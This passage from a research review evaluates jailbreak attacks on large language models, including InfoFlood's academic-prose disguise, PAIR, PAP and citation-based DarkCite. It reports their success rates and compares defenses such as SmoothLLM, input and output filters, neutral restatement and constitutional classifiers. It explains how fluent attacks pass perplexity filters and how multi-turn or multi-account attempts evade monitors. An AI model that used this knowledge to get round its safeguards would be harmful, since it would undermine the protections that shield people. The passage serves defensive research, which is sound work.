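In the other study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest attack, which explores a branching tree of rewritten prompts, succeeded on 8.52% of the requests for Claude Opus 4.8, 5.02% for Fable 5 and 8.75% for Fable 5.1, which Franco added in a later revision. Encodings and other fixed disguises almost never worked on the two models tested against them.

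Franco used an unusually strict standard, counting an attack as successful only if an initial scorer flagged the reply and at least four of five judge models from different companies also rated it harmful. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the flagged replies in one set of attacks but only 15.5% in another. A single judge's count of successes can therefore be nearly right or about six times too high, so no standard discount can correct InfoFlood's figures.

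The success rates are low partly because the models sometimes did not reply. In the two attacks tried on all three models, Fable 5 gave a non-empty answer to only 56.1% of attempts. Among requests that got an answer, the tree-based attack succeeded about 10% of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and 12% on Fable 5.1. The attacks also worked much more often than average on some subjects. On Fable 5.1, they succeeded with 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation.

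Both Franco's study and InfoFlood's tested PAIR and PAP, so their results can be roughly compared. PAIR succeeded on 23% to 34% of requests against GPT-4o, depending on the collection, and on 7.66% against Opus 4.8. PAP succeeded on 4% to 6% against GPT-4o, 3% against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The comparison is only weak evidence because the requests, judges and settings all differed. It suggests that newer models are harder to break by repeated rewriting (PAIR), while resistance to persuasive framing (PAP) varies from one release to the next.

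## Which defenses address it

Yadav and colleagues tested InfoFlood against three defenses. OpenAI's moderation filter and Perspective API made almost no difference. SmoothLLM cut the attack's successes by about a third, although the paper's abstract lists it among the defenses that fail. Nobody seems to have published a test of any other defense against InfoFlood, so the only evidence for the alternatives is their results against similar attacks.

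### Filters on the request

OpenAI's moderation filter is a classifier that scores text for categories such as hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful. News sites and forums have used it to moderate discussions.

The moderation filter lowered InfoFlood's success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, and Perspective API did not lower it at all. The second result was predictable, because a polite request can still ask for help with a crime.

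The abstract calls these tools "post-processing" defenses, but the researchers ran both filters on the rewritten query, where the harmful request is disguised. The test therefore doesn't show whether a filter on the model's answer would have caught the harm.

The InfoFlood paper also offers little evidence on filters built specifically to catch jailbreaks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested one such filter, WildGuard, on five other attacks against two older models. When WildGuard checked only the requests, it cut the attacks' success rates by 80% on average. One of the five attacks, ReNeLLM, rewrites requests as InfoFlood does, but none imitates academic prose at length.

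### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, designed their defense mainly for token-level attacks. They had noticed that the strings these attacks add are fragile. Changing about 10% of the characters in a string could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM uses this fragility in four steps:

1. It makes several copies of the user's message, typically no more than twenty.
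2. It randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy. The changes can fall anywhere in the message, because the defense doesn't know where an added string might be.
3. It sends every copy to the model and checks whether each reply amounts to a jailbreak.
4. It takes a majority vote and returns a random reply from the winning side.

The vote helps only if a single altered copy usually fails to jailbreak the model. Let α be the probability that it fails. With ten copies, and a tie counting in the defense's favor, the defense works if at least five fail, which has the probability

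Σ C(10, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(10 − *t*), summed from *t* = 5 to 10.

The defense works 99% of the time if α is 0.8 but only 3% of the time if α is 0.2, which is worse than sending a single altered copy. A token-level attack should have a high α, because a few changed characters can ruin the string. A fluent request contains no such string, and a model can usually understand it despite some misspellings, so its α should be low.

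InfoFlood did not fit this prediction well. On JailbreakBench, SmoothLLM lowered the attack's success rate from 96% to 61% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 86% to 56% on GPT-4o, from 96% to 66% on Llama 3.1 and from 75% to 47% on Gemini 2.0. The paper gives the drop for GPT-4o as 40 points, but 86 minus 56 is 30, so one of the reported figures must be wrong.

An attack that still works on roughly half to two-thirds of requests remains a serious problem. But the abstract's statement that all three defenses "fail to mitigate" it leaves out a large difference between SmoothLLM and the two filters.

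SmoothLLM had already given partial protection against PAIR, a fluent attack. In their own tests, Robey and colleagues found that it halved PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 and on Vicuna, an older open model, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

The defense takes a lot of compute, because ten copies require ten answers from the model. It can also make ordinary answers worse. With twenty copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues partly fixed this by answering the original message whenever the vote finds no jailbreak.

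### An audit with a different result

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy reported that SmoothLLM did not consistently protect against fluent jailbreaks. They tested six defenses on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their 100 single-message prompts came from more than 40 public sources and included role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios.

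| Defense | What it does | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters, then takes a vote | 15.17% |
| Semantic smoothing | Paraphrases or otherwise rewrites the message, then takes a vote | 16.00% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hides random words, has the model fill them in, then takes a vote | 10.66% |
| Erase-and-check | Deletes text from the end and filters what remains | 13.16% |
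| Perplexity filter | Looks for statistically unusual text | 11.53% |

The sixth defense monitors whole conversations, so they tested it on a different kind of attack.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed paraphrasing instead of SmoothLLM's character changes, which gave only moderate protection against attacks such as PAIR and made ordinary answers worse. But a good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it also keeps the role-play in a role-play jailbreak.

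The perplexity filter flagged no prompts in 3,000 trials. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is very high for the gibberish that many token-level attacks use. The audit's fluent prompts scored no higher than ordinary text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most legitimate messages. InfoFlood's grammatical prose would probably pass this filter too.

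The averages are misleading because four of the six models refused every single-message attack without any defense, so a defense could not improve their results. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 24% of the time on Phi-4 and 56% of the time on Granite 4.1. SmoothLLM raised the success rate on Phi-4 to 38% and lowered it on Granite to 49%.

Pratap and colleagues suggest that the random changes weakened Phi-4's safety behavior. The evidence for this is thin, because the increase has a *p*-value of about 0.03 and about one of the 30 comparisons would reach that level by chance. The attack's success rate on Gemma also rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, which can only block messages and flagged none, so differences of several points can arise without any effect from the defense. The audit is good evidence that SmoothLLM did little against these prompts, but not that it makes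 models less safe.

### Why the two tests disagree

The attacks were very different. InfoFlood revises its text for a particular model and stops at the first success, so many of its final queries may only just work, and changing a few characters could make the model refuse again. PAIR also stops when it succeeds, which may be why SmoothLLM had some effect on it. The audit used publicly shared prompts, and sharing probably favors prompts that work reliably. A long role-play scenario also repeats its premise many times, so it can still work with many typing errors.

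Jargon may also be easier to damage. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a four-letter word survives intact about 66% of the time, but a twelve-letter word only about 28%. A model that misreads several technical terms might give a vaguer answer. InfoFlood's judge required a perfect score, so a vague answer would count as a success for the defense. The audit's judge looked for meaningful compliance, which is easier for an attack to achieve.

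Some of the drop may come from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the changed characters, since a query that worked once can fail when the attacker sends it again. Resending InfoFlood's successful queries unaltered would measure this effect.

The rules for counting successes can produce a similar effect. In *The Dark Side of Trust*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested a related defense, RA-LLM, against their own attack, DarkCite. RA-LLM deletes random parts of a message, and DarkCite supports harmful requests with invented citations. On Llama 2, the defense reduced DarkCite's success rate from 76% to 29%. But they counted a request as a success without the defense if any of three tries worked, and with the defense only if all three did. If the tries were independent, a prompt that worked 70% of the time would score 97% under the first rule and 34% under the second, even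 if the deletions did nothing.

SmoothLLM probably offers some protection against InfoFlood, since the drop was similar on all four models. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the defense itself.

### Restating the request plainly

Another defense removes the disguising language before the model sees the request. In November 2025, Panda and Rai tested this on harmful requests rewritten in eleven styles, such as fearful, curious, flattering and polite. A second model, GPT-4.1, restated each request in neutral language before passing it to one of sixteen target models. The attack success rate fell for every target model on all three collections of requests. The table gives the average across these models.

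| Requests | Original wording | Rewritten in a style | Restated neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 8% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 11% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 6% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, one of InfoFlood's targets, the rate on JailbreakHub fell from 60.9% to 7.0%. The defense worked less well for some other models, such as Command R+, which still gave unsafe replies to 26% of the restated HarmBench requests.

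Panda and Rai conclude that style causes much of the jailbreaks' success. The results for MultiJail and HarmBench fit this conclusion, because restating the requests returned the success rates to about their original levels. On JailbreakHub, however, the restated requests succeeded much less often than the originals, which had no added style to remove. GPT-4.1 must therefore have changed something besides added style, perhaps by toning down the requests or leaving out parts of them. Such changes are useful when a request is harmful, but they could also remove important details from a legitimate request.

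This defense seems promising against InfoFlood because it doesn't depend on knowing why the attack works. A plain restatement would remove the complexity, the unusual style and the invented citations together. It also differs from the paraphrasing in the audit, which was meant to preserve the message rather than remove its framing.

But none of the eleven styles was dense academic prose, and Panda and Rai did not test attackers who adapt to the defense. The restating model also has to interpret convoluted queries correctly. If its restatement omits the harmful aim, the target will probably receive a harmless question, so the mistake does little damage. The danger is a restatement that keeps the aim and enough of the disguise to avoid a refusal. The defense also requires an extra call to a capable model for every message.

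### Checking the citations

Because InfoFlood invents references, a simpler test could be to check whether the cited papers exist. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this against DarkCite by instructing the model to verify any references and tell the user when it could not. On average, the share of attacks that the models resisted rose from 11% to 52%.

Instructing the models to check the cited material for potential harm raised the share of attacks resisted to 74%. This worked better than the authenticity check on all four models, and on GPT-4 it raised the share to 99%, compared with 53% for the authenticity check. This suggests that directing a model's attention to harm is more useful than directing it to whether the citation is true. Neither instruction helped Vicuna much, which resisted only 13% of attacks even with the harm check.

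The authenticity check relied on what the model remembered from training, with no lookup, so it could not reliably distinguish an invented paper from a real one that was recent or obscure. Searching a publication database would be more accurate, but an attacker could respond by citing real papers or none at all. InfoFlood could make that change automatically when it revises a failed query. Citation checking would stop the attack only if the references were essential to it, which seems doubtful.

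### Training a filter on the attack

404 Media (2025) reported that Yadav and colleagues called for "stronger defenses against adversarial linguistic manipulation". InfoFlood can easily produce large numbers of training examples for guardrails, and a filter trained on them would probably recognize similar queries.

The training data would also need harmless requests in the same style, or the filter could learn to treat academic prose itself as a sign of danger. The classifier Wang and colleagues built on Llama's embeddings made a similar mistake.

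Even a filter trained well on InfoFlood prompts might recognize only that style of phrasing. If InfoFlood works because safety training covers too few styles, adding one more would still leave models vulnerable to others. Yadav and colleagues have not published a test of such a filter, so it is unclear how far its protection would extend.

### Checking the answer

Filtering the reply avoids part of this problem, because the attacker chooses the wording of the request but controls the reply only indirectly. The reply must also contain usable information to help the attacker. It may still be hard to classify if the model imitates the request's academic tone.

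*CASCADE* tested several such filters on the same five attacks. Llama Guard cut success rates by 67% on average and WildGuard by 71%. Using both, so that either could block a reply, cut success rates by 84% but lowered the measured quality of ordinary answers by about 7%. WildGuard did slightly better when it checked requests instead of replies, so checking replies is not always better. Checking both requests and replies gave the best results.

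One combination of request and answer filters cut the attack's success rates by 95% and added about half a second to each response. Another, which also added a safety reminder to the user's message, cut them by 97% but added about two seconds. On two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both combinations cut success rates by 92% to 100%.

Anthropic has reported similar results for its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained one filter to check requests and another to check the answer as the model writes it. The filters cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. But they focused mainly on information about weapons of mass destruction, while InfoFlood's test requests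 cover a much wider range of harms, many of them harder to define.

Because InfoFlood needs repeated tries, a company could also watch for accounts that keep sending reworded versions of a refused request. Some providers already apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. An attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts, but that takes more effort.

### Training models to reason about intent

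The audit's clearest result is that, for single messages, any of the four resistant models with no added defense was safer than Phi-4 or Granite with any of the defenses tested. Better safety training might therefore protect against InfoFlood more effectively than any of these defenses.

One defense is to train a model to think about what a request is for before answering. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught models the text of the company's safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before replying. They reported better resistance to jailbreaks and fewer refusals of harmless requests. In principle this suits InfoFlood well, because a model that first states the request in plain words removes much of its disguise. The extra reasoning makes each answer slower and more expensive.

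Reasoning does not guarantee safety, however. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, refused all 100 of the audit's single-message attacks. When Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four messages, it complied 75.7% of the time, more often than any other model. The conversation monitor was running during these tests, but across the six models it flagged only 12% of the successful attacks, and it also flagged 15% of the conversations where no jailbreak occurred.

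### The cost to legitimate users

Many people have good reasons to write long, technical questions with citations. A toxicologist may ask how a poison acts, and a security researcher may ask how a piece of malware spreads. If a defense treats their style as suspicious, they will receive more refusals than people who ask about the same subjects casually.

Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block many honest questions. If one in 10,000 technical questions is an attack and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones, it blocks about 100 honest questions for every attack it receives.

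Real error rates depend heavily on the filter and the questions. *CASCADE* used 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The two newer models answered all of them when they had no added defenses. The two combinations of request and answer filters blocked 7% to 8% of the prompts. A lighter pair of filters that checked only requests blocked 1.2% and still cut attack success by 85% to 90%. These prompts were meant to be difficult, so the rates for everyday questions should be lower. None of these studies measured the rate for scientists' questions.

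The other defenses can harm technical work even without refusing a request. SmoothLLM's random changes could turn the name of one drug or gene into another, unless the system answers the original message after the vote. Restating a question plainly may drop a qualification it depends on. A model that treats citations as suspect may decline to discuss a genuine paper published after its training ended. An answer filter usually burdens technical users less, because it can judge the information in the reply however formal the question was. It will still block some legitimate work on dangerous subjects, where a researcher and an attacker may need the same facts.
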